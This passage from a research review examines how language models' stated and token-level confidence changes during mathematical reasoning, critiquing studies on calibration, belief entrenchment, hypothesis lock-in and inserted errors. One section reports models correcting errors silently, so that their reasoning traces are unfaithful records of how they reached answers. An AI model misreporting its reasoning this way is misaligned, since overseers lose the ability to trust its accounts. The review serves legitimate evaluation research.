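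So we can't infer much about mathematics from the decline in accuracy, but the upward drift is still relevant. If a model gains no new information from its reasoning, its estimates should not rise systematically, but Gemini's did. If reasoning text can raise estimates without new evidence, it may do the same in mathematics, where correct steps also provide real information. To measure this effect in mathematics, we would need problems on which extra reasoning makes no progress, so that any rise in confidence must come from the text alone.

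### Results from models since replaced

All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released successors. The results on effort come only from o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, those on the second-pass test from the same two models and DeepSeek R1, and the fine-grained budget curve from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences between models in the second-pass test are the least likely to carry over to newer models, since they already varied in direction among three models of the same generation. The advantage of reasoning models over their counterparts rests on broader evidence. Yoon and colleagues found that it grew with model size on NonambigQA, so there is some reason to expect it in larger models.

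Repeating the mathematical tests on a much stronger model would require harder problems. A model that solves 97% of AIME problems gets about two of the 60 wrong, which leaves only those two for testing whether its confidence is lower when its answer is wrong.

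## How confidence moves within one chain of reasoning

Comparing reasoning budgets shows a model's final confidence, but not when the model reached it. A model might reach 0.9 gradually as it works through the calculation, or it might have been at 0.9 before it started writing, in which case the reasoning contributed nothing. Yoon and colleagues examined traces on factual questions and found that calibration mostly improved as the reasoning proceeded. Studies of mathematical traces seem to conflict, largely because researchers recorded different probabilities. Some found that confidence in right and wrong answers diverges over the trace, while others found that it rises equally for both.

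### Cutting a trace and forcing an answer

The usual tool is the checkpoint method, which Yoon and colleagues also used. Researchers cut a finished trace at several points, make the model answer immediately from each cut, and record the answer and its probability. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length. At each point they ask for the answer several times and compute the share that match the answer the model gave after the full trace. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measure the probability of the eventual answer directly at each token of the trace.

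Both groups follow the model's confidence in the answer it eventually gave, which would rise even if the model were perfectly calibrated. If a calibrated reasoner starts at 0.5 for each of two answers and ends up certain of one, its confidence in that answer has risen from 0.5 to 1, whichever answer it picks. A rising curve by itself is therefore not evidence of progress or of a fault. To tell whether confidence moves toward the truth, one has to compare the curves for right and wrong answers, or follow a claim chosen in advance.

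Cutting a trace short to ask for an answer may also change the answer or confidence being measured. Suppose a model is multiplying 17 by 24, and the experimenter cuts the trace after "17 × 20 = 340". The model may reply 408, because it can add the missing 68 without writing it down, or 340, because that is the last number in the trace. The first reply includes computation that the trace had not reached, and the model would probably never have given the second if it had been allowed to continue. A low probability at a cut may likewise result from being asked for an answer mid-argument rather than from uncertainty about the mathematics.

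One can also let the model continue from each cut many times and count how often it reaches each final answer, which avoids forcing an answer at the cut. This takes far more compute, and it measures what the model is likely to answer later rather than what it would answer now.

### Token probabilities along a solution

The way to track confidence that takes the least compute uses only the token probabilities from the original run, without truncating the reasoning. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, solve 300 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. He averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each step, converted the average into a confidence between 0 and 1, and compared it with whether the final answer was correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at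 the eighth, and Zhao concludes that calibration gets worse as the reasoning proceeds.

The figures do not support this conclusion. At the first step, all 300 confidence scores lay between 0.802 and 0.818. The model solved 63% of the problems, so the ECE at that step is the gap between 0.81 and 0.63. According to Zhao, average confidence hardly changed at later steps, so an ECE of 0.312 at the eighth step means that about half of the traces that got that far ended in a correct answer. But only long solutions have an eighth step, and these tend to belong to hard problems. That could produce the whole rise in ECE even if confidence never moved within a single trace. The trend, which Zhao calls monotone, is also weak. The rank correlation between step and ECE was 0.27 (p = 0.45), and it would be 1 if ECE rose at every step.

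Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, used the same kind of signal but separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, they plotted the average token probability from the start of the solution up to each point. The curves for the two groups coincide at first, since many solutions open with similar phrases. After that, the average tends to rise in solutions that end correctly and fall in the others.

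Uncertainty partway through a solution can lower the average probability of its tokens without lowering the probability of the final answer. Suppose two solutions have 100 tokens each. In the first, every token has a probability of 0.99, so the average is also 0.99. In the second, the model's probability is split among several continuations at five places, and the tokens it chooses there have a probability of only 0.4. The other 95 tokens still have a probability of 0.99, so the average is 0.96. The final answer may have a probability of 0.99 in both solutions.

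In line with this, averaging token probabilities over the whole solution gave a lower ECE than averaging them over the answer's tokens in all 15 combinations of five models and three sets of word problems. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the ECEs were 0.053 and 0.166. Some of this success is luck, because the model's average token probability happens to lie near its accuracy on GSM8K. On GSMHard, a harder set, its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 35.0% and the ECE of the whole-solution average rose to 0.457. Average confidence can be no higher than accuracy plus ECE, which is 0.88 on GSM8K and 0.81 on GSMHard. The real average on GSMHard is probably close to that limit, so confidence fell by at most about 7 points while accuracy fell by 47.

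Zhao's data show the same weak signal. The token probabilities of the first step alone had a rank correlation of 0.17 with the correctness of the final answer. His results are compatible with those of Ma and colleagues, because answers with higher probabilities are slightly more likely to be right, even though the probabilities barely change with problem difficulty.

### The probability of the final answer

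Welch and colleagues measured how the probability of a model's final answer changed as it reasoned. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B-IT, which takes images as well as text, on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. At each point in the trace, they computed the probability of the answer the model would eventually give and subtracted the probability of that answer before any reasoning. The curves for right and wrong answers stayed close together throughout.

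They call their explanation implicit answer conditioning. It extends to reasoning traces what Kim and Kang found for shorter prompts, that the text before an answer can raise the answer's probability. If a trace contains the line "2*x* = 14", the token 7 will have a high probability even if the equation should have read 2*x* = 12.

Reasoning also made the ranking of answers by confidence worse, which an equal gain for every answer would not have done. Welch and colleagues measure this ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which compares how fast the error rate falls when one discards the least confident answers first with how fast it would fall under a perfect ordering. A random ordering scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. With reasoning, accuracy on MathVista rose from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the ratio computed from the answer's probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219. The two ratios are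 not fully comparable, because the model gave different answers with and without reasoning, and the errors that remain after reasoning may be harder to spot than the ones it removes.

In a further experiment, Welch and colleagues kept the answers fixed, replaced every occurrence of the final answer in the trace with a placeholder, and recomputed the answer's probability. On OK-VQA, a set of general questions about pictures, this raised the ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On MathVista, hiding the answer raised the ratio from 0.115 to 0.200, far below the 0.522 without reasoning, and hiding random tokens lowered it to −0.032. The smaller recovery on MathVista fits the explanation, since a derivation can determine its result even when the number is hidden. But it also means that the direct evidence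 for the mechanism comes mainly from non-mathematical questions.

As an extreme case, Welch and colleagues also asked the model to reason about and answer each of 200 MathVista questions repeatedly, with everything it had written before still in view. From the second answer on, the probability was almost 1. They note that the model grew more certain as it repeated itself, but not more accurate.

For the same model and questions, reasoning raised the ratio under other measures of confidence, from 0.345 to 0.684 for self-consistency over ten runs and from 0.473 to 0.557 for a version of P(True), in which the model judges its own answer. The measures differed even more for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version of the model trained to reason, which scored 0.011 with the answer's probability and 0.767 with self-consistency. Depending on which of these two measures someone used, they would conclude that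 reasoning had either destroyed the link between the model's confidence and its correctness or greatly strengthened it.

### Following all the answers at once

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, let the model continue from each cut instead of forcing an answer. They tested sixteen open models on GSM8K, SVAMP (another set of word problems), algebra problems from the MATH competition set, and the science questions of ARC. For each question they generated one trace of up to 600 tokens, cut it every 16 tokens, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. This gives a distribution over final answers at each cut, which changes along the trace. In one of their examples, most continuations from early cuts end in 12, but 18 becomes the most common answer at later cuts.

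Many earlier studies record only the entropy of this distribution, a measure of how widely it is spread, which can miss such a reversal. If 12 has 75% and 18 has 25%, and the two then change places, the entropy stays the same. With the full distribution, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues can sort traces by what happened to the correct answer. In some traces it was the most likely answer throughout. In others it started behind and took the lead, which they call a rescue. In some failures the correct answer never led, and in others it led at the start but lost its lead, so further reasoning moved the model away from the truth. Models with similar accuracy had noticeably different proportions of these kinds of trace. The count of reversals is less reliable than the general picture because, with only 16 samples, two equally likely answers will often change places in the estimates even though nothing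 in the model has changed.

Zhao used a similar method in the second half of his study, sampling five completions after every step and computing the entropy of their answers. In 221 of the 300 traces, entropy never rose between steps by more than a tiny tolerance. Of these, 68.8% reached the correct answer, against 46.8% of the others. On 500 problems from MATH, the accuracies were 63.7% and 30.4%. Shorter traces have fewer steps at which entropy can rise, but the difference persisted when Zhao controlled for length and other signs of difficulty. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, he reports 93.2% and 81.7%. This implies an overall accuracy of about 90%, compared with 63% in the first run, so the two runs evidently differed in more than size.

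The total drop in entropy did not predict whether an answer was correct, so a model's confidence in a wrong answer can rise as much as its confidence in a right one.

| Study | Model | Questions | What the researchers recorded | Result along the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | Average probability of the tokens in each step | Level nearly constant; ECE higher at late steps |
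| Ma and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | Running average over all tokens so far | Right and wrong solutions separate |
| Welch and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | Probability of the eventual answer | Equal rise for right and wrong answers |
| Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues | Sixteen open models | GSM8K, SVAMP, MATH algebra, ARC | Share of continuations that end in each answer | Large differences between traces of the same model |

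The results disagree mostly because the studies use different signals of confidence. Token probabilities over the whole text reflect uncertainty on the way to an answer, while the probability of the answer given the text mostly reflects that the text has reached a conclusion. The best evidence for this is that Welch and colleagues obtained opposite results from two signals with the same model and questions. The kind of question may also matter. On MathVista, a model can misread a diagram and then calculate correctly from the wrong numbers, and nothing in the reasoning would make the answer look doubtful. On text-only word problems, more of the errors presumably occur in the reasoning itself, where signs of uncertainty can accompany them.

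### Answers settled before the reasoning

Gai and colleagues ask whether the shape of the confidence curve is related to the quality of the argument. They distinguish progressive confidence, which builds gradually, from premature confidence, which is high from the start. They classify each trace by the rank correlation ρ between the position of the cut and the share of forced answers that agree with the final one. A trace with ρ below 0.4 counts as prematurely confident.

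The score is rather crude because it depends only on the order of the values. Suppose the share is 0 before the model has written anything and 1 at all ten later cuts. The model has settled on its answer within the first tenth of the trace, yet ρ is 0.5 and the trace counts as progressive. A curve that rises steadily from 0.95 to 0.99 gets a ρ of 1. Gai and colleagues checked their classification against a second score that accounts for the size of the changes, and the two agreed on more than 87% of traces.

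They applied this to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-32B on four sets of questions, none of them mathematical, and had OpenAI's o3-mini check each trace statement by statement for logical flaws. Prematurely confident traces contained more flaws on all four sets. The difference was large on the commonsense questions of CSQA (0.47 flaws per trace against 0.17) and clear on questions from the American law school admission test (5.84 against 4.36). It was small on the science questions of GPQA (2.78 against 2.50) and the multi-step puzzles of MuSR (1.14 against 1.05). The gap on CSQA also appeared among correctly answered questions, so wrong answers do not explain it. With the threshold at 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident traces that reached correct answers had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

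The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. In one CSQA trace, the question asked what a character might not like. The model argued that he would probably like "control model" rather than "manual", then answered "manual". Gai and colleagues' monitor marked this answer as contradicting the trace's own argument. From the first cut onward, at least 92% of the forced answers had been "manual". Whether this trace is flawed seems debatable, and the flaw counts depend on the judgement of another language model.

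The closest test to mathematics used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 936 from 467, 55 and 524 with (467 + 524) − 55. On 100 problems, 37.3% of the traces with ρ below 0.5 contained a shortcut in the logic, compared with 11.8% of the rest. But here Gai and colleagues counted how often the forced answer was correct, not how often it matched the model's final answer. If a trace never gets near a solution, its share of correct answers is 0 at every cut, so its curve doesn't rise and it is classed as "premature", even though the model was not confident of any answer. Among correct answers only, the rates were 13.3% and 6.2%, a difference of a few traces, since there were at most 100 problems.

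Early commitment can also be harmless. In the data of Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, models settled on an answer earlier than average in the most accurate combinations of model and task. Someone asked for 7 × 8 knows the answer before explaining it, so the explanation can be careless without doing harm. Gai and colleagues found that larger models commit earlier even before reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because they can answer more of the questions immediately.

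Their remedy changes how the model learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a trace for a correct final answer. Gai and colleagues add a term that depends on the confidence curve. They cut the trace at six points, measure the share *c<sub>k</sub>* of forced answers that are correct at each, and subtract from the reward signal the penalty

$$P = \eta\,(0.5c_1 + 0.3c_2 + 0.1c_3 - 0.1c_4 - 0.3c_5 - 0.5c_6),$$

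where η sets its strength. A negative penalty is a bonus. The table shows some cases with η = 1.

| Share of correct forced answers at the six cuts | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.9 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.7 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | −0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | +0.9 |

A model that could answer correctly at the start gets no bonus, and neither does one that never reaches the answer. The largest bonus goes to a trace that starts with no real chance of a correct answer and turns into a solution halfway through. The term therefore rewards reasoning that helps the model reach the correct answer, and calculating it requires knowing that answer.

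On hard Countdown problems, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 19.1% to 61.1% and cut the share of traces with flaws from 93.5% to 45.5%. Part of the accuracy gain comes from partial credit, since an incorrect trace earns a bonus if it passes near the solution. When Gai and colleagues applied the bonus only to correct traces, accuracy still rose by 24 points. The gains in competition mathematics were much smaller. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 at least once in 64 attempts, up from 11. On a larger set of hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 32.2% to 35.1%. These are gains in solving problems, and a model trained this way could still state 95% confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

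### Predictable changes of belief

People who expect to be more convinced of a claim tomorrow have a reason to be more convinced today. This is the martingale property in probability theory, which requires the expected future credence to equal the current one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a long-run version of it for logical inductors. An individual credence can change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict from its current value alone whether it will rise or fall on average.

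He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this condition into a measurement. For each claim *i*, let *b<sub>i</sub>* be the credence before some reasoning and Δ*b<sub>i</sub>* the change that the reasoning brings. The Martingale Score is the slope of a straight line fitted to the changes as a function of the initial credences:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \overline{b})}{\sum_i (b_i - \overline{b})^2}$$

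If M is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 confidence gains on average 0.03 more confidence than one that starts at 0.5. He et al. interpret a positive M as belief entrenchment, a tendency for the model to move further in the direction it already leans.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in three domains. The models forecast events from Metaculus and Polymarket, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and assigned a belief between 0 and 1 at each step. With chain-of-thought reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instruction had a positive score. The average per step was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. All three exceptions occurred on papers when the instruction told the model to stick to its initial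 view, where one would least expect them. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, no score differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in GPT-4o's readings cannot explain the positive scores and are more likely to make them understate the effect. If GPT-4o reads an initial belief too high by accident, the later change looks too small, which pushes the slope down.

The meaning of a positive score is less clear. Suppose a model gives half of its claims a credence of 0.6 and the other half 0.4, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second are true. Further reasoning then moves its credence to 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. The average credence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first group and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second. The changes differ by 0.4 and the initial credences by 0.2, so the slope is 2. He and colleagues would interpret this as extreme entrenchment,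 although the model was initially underconfident and then reasoned perfectly.

| Reasoner | True among claims first held at 0.6 and 0.4 | Final credences | M | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid, then finds the truth | 80% and 20% | 1 or 0, always right | 2 | 0.20 → 0 |
| Entrenched | 60% and 40% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| Erratic | 60% and 40% | 0.3 higher or lower at random | 0 | 0.24 → 0.33 |

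The entrenched reasoner started with good credences and made them worse by moving them further in the direction they already leaned. The erratic reasoner has a perfect score of zero but ends up with the worst credences. The timid reasoner's predictable changes all violate the martingale property, but its first credences were wrong and the reasoning corrects them. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often the claims are true.

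He and colleagues have this information for forecasts, where it favours their interpretation. Conditions with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores, and many Brier scores were around 0.25, the result of answering 0.5 every time. If a timid model were reasoning its way to the truth, scores further from zero would go with better Brier scores. For predictions of paper acceptance, they found no link between the two, which they attribute to noise in acceptance decisions. Opinions have no true answer to compare with.

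None of the three domains is mathematical. The ambiguity would matter more in mathematics, where a model can start with a credence near 0.5 and then settle the claim by calculation. If its first credences lean toward the truth but are too cautious, its score will be positive even though its reasoning is excellent. But when the claims have known truth values, an experimenter can check whether the first credences are calibrated before interpreting the slope.

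The measure of confidence also matters. The distributions that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate satisfy the martingale property automatically. If 60% of a model's continuations from some point in its reasoning end in the answer 12, then this share, averaged over the next sentences the model might write, is still 60%. This holds however well the model reasons. A Martingale Score computed from such shares would be zero apart from sampling error, so it could not detect entrenchment. Stated beliefs and forced answers do not automatically satisfy the property, so a test can find that they violate it.

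Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, avoid the problem of the timid reasoner by having the model answer without reasoning. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same CommonsenseQA multiple-choice question repeatedly in one long reply, and computed its probabilities for the options before each answer. Earlier answers to the same question add no information about which option is correct, so the average probabilities should stay where they began. Instead, the averages drifted for about five answers and then settled. When the researchers put five answers from separate runs of the model into the prompt, most of the drift disappeared. They note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

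In the repeated rounds on MathVista, the model was almost certain of its answer after giving just one earlier answer. The instructions may explain part of the difference. Kim and colleagues asked for a series of samples and showed a format in which the answers varied, while Welch and colleagues had the model reconsider the question each time. In both experiments the model produced the earlier answers itself, so neither shows how its confidence would respond to an error someone else put in the text.

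## Confidence after a wrong step

A derivation that contains a mistake can still hold together from the next line to the end. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, give an example of a question that invites such a mistake. A box holds two red and two blue balls, and someone draws two of them without putting the first one back. What is the probability that both are red? A model might write:

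1. Half of the balls are red, so the first ball is red with probability 1/2.
2. Whatever the first ball was, the second is red with probability 1/2.
3. Both balls are therefore red with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
4. By symmetry, both balls are blue with probability 1/4.
5. The remaining case, one ball of each colour, has probability 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.
6. The three cases add up to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1, as they should.

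The mistake is in line 2. After a red ball is drawn, only one of the remaining three is red, so the answer is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Lines 3 to 5 follow correctly from line 2. Line 6 checks that the probabilities of the three cases add up to 1, but this check would pass whatever probability *s* the model used in line 2 for a second ball of the same colour, because the cases would come to *s*/2, *s*/2 and 1 − *s*. Listing the six possible pairs of balls, only one of which has two red balls, would have exposed the mistake because it doesn't rely on line 2.

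A successful check should raise confidence less if it would often succeed even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a reasoner assigns line 2 a probability of 0.6 and runs four independent checks, each of which succeeds 90% of the time if the line is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong. Four successes multiply the odds by 1.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 10.5, and raise the probability to 0.94. Four checks like the one in line 6 would succeed whether or not line 2 is right, so the probability should stay at 0.6, but a reasoner that treats every consistent line as an independent check will still raise it to 0.94.

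### A model in which the first idea never changes

Hiremath and Hiremath turn this into a simple model of overconfidence, which they call hypothesis lock-in. The language model first settles on a hypothesis *h*<sub>0</sub>, such as "the answer is 1/4". It then writes its reasoning one token at a time, with *h*<sub>0</sub> and everything written so far in view. Its confidence depends on the share of the tokens *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R<sub>t</sub>* that support the hypothesis:

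$$C_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbf{1}[R_i \text{ supports } h_0]$$

The more the text already supports *h*<sub>0</sub>, the more likely the next token is to support it too, so *C<sub>t</sub>* and confidence tend to grow together. Whether the answer is correct depends only on *h*<sub>0</sub>, which stays fixed. Longer reasoning therefore raises confidence without changing accuracy. This rise is predictable from the start, so it violates the martingale property.

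A model that keeps its first hypothesis and grows more confident as it reasons can become better calibrated before it becomes worse. If 70% of first hypotheses are right and average confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.95, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to zero and then grows to 25. Hiremath and Hiremath predict the same U-shaped curve, but they attribute the early improvement to reasoning that corrects errors, which can't happen if the first hypothesis never changes.

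The obvious objection to Hiremath and Hiremath's propositions is that reasoning models can revise their first hypothesis. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found traces in which the model first favoured a wrong answer and later favoured the correct one. Mathematics also gives a model more chances to detect a mistake than most subjects do, because a false line often leads to something impossible, such as a negative length. Hiremath and Hiremath accept this and present their propositions as an idealisation. That idealisation may still describe traces without revision, including many that Gai and colleagues classed as prematurely confident.

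### Forty-seven trap questions

To test the idea, Hiremath and Hiremath wrote 47 questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, on topics such as counting, probability and logic. They gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B with four different instructions, ranging from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. After each response, they asked the model for its confidence from 0 to 1. They ran the whole experiment three times. The table gives their results, with average confidence calculated from the other columns.

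| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The last two columns contradict each other, because a model's average confidence can differ from its accuracy by at most its ECE. With the longest reasoning, the ECE must therefore be at least 0.245, but the published value is 0.015. All four published ECEs are too low, by factors of about 2 to 17, and averaging over three runs cannot produce errors this large. Either one column is wrong or the two describe different sets of responses.

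Hiremath and Hiremath base their main finding on the ECE column, where calibration is worst after two or three sentences of reasoning. If the accuracy and gap columns are right, however, calibration was worst with no reasoning and best with the longest reasoning. Average confidence was already 95% before the model reasoned, so it had little room to rise. Accuracy improved by 28 points, which would not have happened under strict lock-in.

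Whichever column is right, only 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) contained both a readable answer and a readable confidence. Excluding the rest may have removed the model's least confident answers, because an unsure model may be more likely to hedge in words. The researchers tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B only without reasoning, so its results don't show the effect of longer budgets. The best evidence for lock-in is a single example. Asked whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" imply that all C are A, the smaller model answered "yes" with a confidence of 1.0, both directly and after a short explanation.

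As a remedy, Hiremath and Hiremath propose stopping the reasoning once stated confidence exceeds an estimate of accuracy by more than 0.1, but they have not tested this rule. The gap in their data is larger than 0.1 under every instruction, so even with a perfect estimate of accuracy, the rule would stop the model at the first check. If that check came early enough, the model would be correct about half the time instead of three quarters of the time, and it would be no less overconfident.

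### Inserting the error

Comparing budgets cannot show how a mistake affects the rest of a trace, because the experimenter does not control where the mistake occurs. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted the mistake themselves. They had OpenAI's o3 write plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer, then placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning, so that the model continued as if it had written the flawed part itself. They tested 12 open reasoning models on 7,186 problems, 1,029 of them mathematical.

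Their main measure is faithfulness, which has two conditions. First, the model's reasoning and answer must support the same conclusion throughout, unless the model explicitly identifies a flaw that justifies a change. Second, the inserted text must have changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. Faithfulness was 28% on the mathematical problems and 70% on legal ones.

The 28% is closer to the share of problems on which models failed to recover from the error than to the share on which they recovered. The table shows how the definition applies to a problem that the model originally solved with consistent reasoning.

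| What the model does after the inserted error | Final answer | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the error to its conclusion | Wrong | Yes |
| Names the error and returns to its original answer | Right | No, because neither conclusion changed |
| Returns to its original answer without mentioning the error | Right | No |
| Reasons to the wrong conclusion but gives the right answer | Right | No |

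On such problems, a model scores well if it is consistently misled. Han and colleagues attribute the low scores in mathematics partly to silent corrections, in which a model drops the error without saying so. These corrections make the trace a poor record of how the model got its answer, but they help accuracy. Han and colleagues also found that for the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo, faithfulness over all seven kinds of task fell from 60% to 46% when reinforcement learning was added after training on example traces. They see this as a loss of integrity in the reasoning, since the reward depends mainly on the final answer. But a model that had learned to recover from errors would also score lower.

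Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) report recovery from errors directly in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* They gave Qwen3-4B 100 competition problems, each with a wrong first step already in place, and told it to correct any errors it noticed. In one problem, about a square and a regular heptagon that share a side, the first step gave the interior angle of a regular *n*-sided polygon as 180*n*/(*n* − 2) degrees instead of 180(*n* − 2)/*n*. A model could catch this by applying the wrong formula to the square, which would give angles of 360°.

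The untuned model solved 20 of the 100 problems with an inserted error. After ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved 19, compared with 41 of 100 problems from the same collection without an inserted error. After training on a mixture of clean and flawed beginnings, it solved 24 with the error and 41 without. Amjith and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes a model more vulnerable to misleading steps and that training on flawed ones makes it more robust. Neither conclusion is secure, because with 100 problems each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, and the untuned and ordinarily trained models differ by one problem and the two training methods by five. The drop from 41 to 19 is much larger, and suggests that a single wrong line at the start roughly halved this small model's accuracy.

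### Telling the model that it is wrong

A model that is confident in a wrong step may also choose checks that can't expose the error. Psychologists study this tendency, known as confirmation bias, with a game in which the player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and tries to find the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" may propose 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. If the real rule is any three increasing numbers, only a triple that breaks the suspected rule, such as 1, 2, 3, would show that the guess is wrong. The first two proposals resemble line 6 of the derivation because they succeed under both rules.

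Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, had eleven language models play this game with a variety of rules. Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games with its thinking mode on and 33% with it off. Yet thinking reduced the share of its proposals that contradicted its current guess from one in three to about one in eight, and the two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. Longer reasoning seems to have helped these models guess better rather than test their guesses more severely. Prompts that encouraged trying opposites or counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that the share of contradictory proposals is an imperfect measure of testing, because a proposal that fits the suspected rule can still refute it if the real rule is narrower.

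They then trained Qwen3-8B on its own transcripts from games in which it had followed the advice to try opposites, and tested it on competition mathematics. If an answer was wrong, they told the model so and let it try again, up to five times. On AIME 2025, the original model solved 33% of the problems within these attempts, and the trained model solved 60%. On Beyond AIME, a harder set, the figures were 30% and 40%. Both differences were narrowly significant (*p* ≈ 0.04). For Qwen3-32B, the gains of 7 and 2 points could easily be due to chance. These figures include the first attempt, so some of the improvement may have come from better first answers rather than better revision.

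Telling a model that its answer is wrong helps a great deal, since it would otherwise have to discover the error itself. Asking again helps much less. *Not One Belief* (2026) followed 81 factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong the second time they came up. Asking again, up to a fifth turn, corrected two of them, while supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. The models and subjects differ too much to compare these figures directly with the AIME results.

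### Whether confidence falls at the error

The experiments with inserted errors and repeated attempts evaluate answers and arguments rather than confidence. A direct test would insert one false line into a solution that a model is likely to complete correctly, then compare the model's confidence before and after that line. A control group would receive a true line of similar length, because any added text may raise confidence. No one appears to have run this experiment in mathematics, though several studies come close.

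*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) examines 2,017 traces with a verified error. The model states its confidence after every step, so we can see whether confidence drops at the first wrong step and whether it later rebounds. According to the paper's title, models "fail to self-monitor" as they write, although words expressing uncertainty do influence how they continue when an experimenter adds them. These errors arose naturally, so they probably occurred where the model was already more prone to error.

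Models that answer questions about images show a similar insensitivity. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence responded only weakly and inconsistently when the reasoning was replaced or removed. The researchers also searched traces for phrases such as "wait" or "I made a mistake" and measured confidence just before the phrase and after the sentence that followed, keeping the answer fixed. For Qwen3-VL-4B, confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases. In a second model, trained specifically for calibration, confidence changed more often but did not systematically fall either. Some of these doubts were presumably about minor details, but a model that writes "I made a mistake" without changing its confidence is at least failing to account for a possible error in its answer.

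A model may have information about its errors that it doesn't use. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Gemma 3 27B reviewed its answers to 7,193 factual questions and confirmed 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, a confirmation multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 0.98/0.68, or 1.44, which would raise a credence of 0.6 to 0.68. A rejection divides the odds by 16, which would lower the same credence to about 0.09. A small classifier distinguished the errors the model would catch from those it would miss, with an AUROC of 0.89, using internal activity recorded before the model was asked to review its answers.

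*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies such classifiers to step-by-step mathematical solutions. Its subtitle calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that the activity indicates an error but does not cause the model to correct it.

Here too, an experiment on inserted errors could reach different conclusions depending on which confidence signal it records. *Not One Belief* tracked three signals in Qwen2.5-7B as a user kept talking to it. The model's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy stayed flat, the probability of the text it produced often rose, and P(True) barely moved.

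### Standing by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence better predicts that its answer is correct or that the model will stand by it. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence, with no indication that anything would follow. Later it saw its answer again and had to decide whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran then used the same confidence figures to calculate an AUROC for each prediction.

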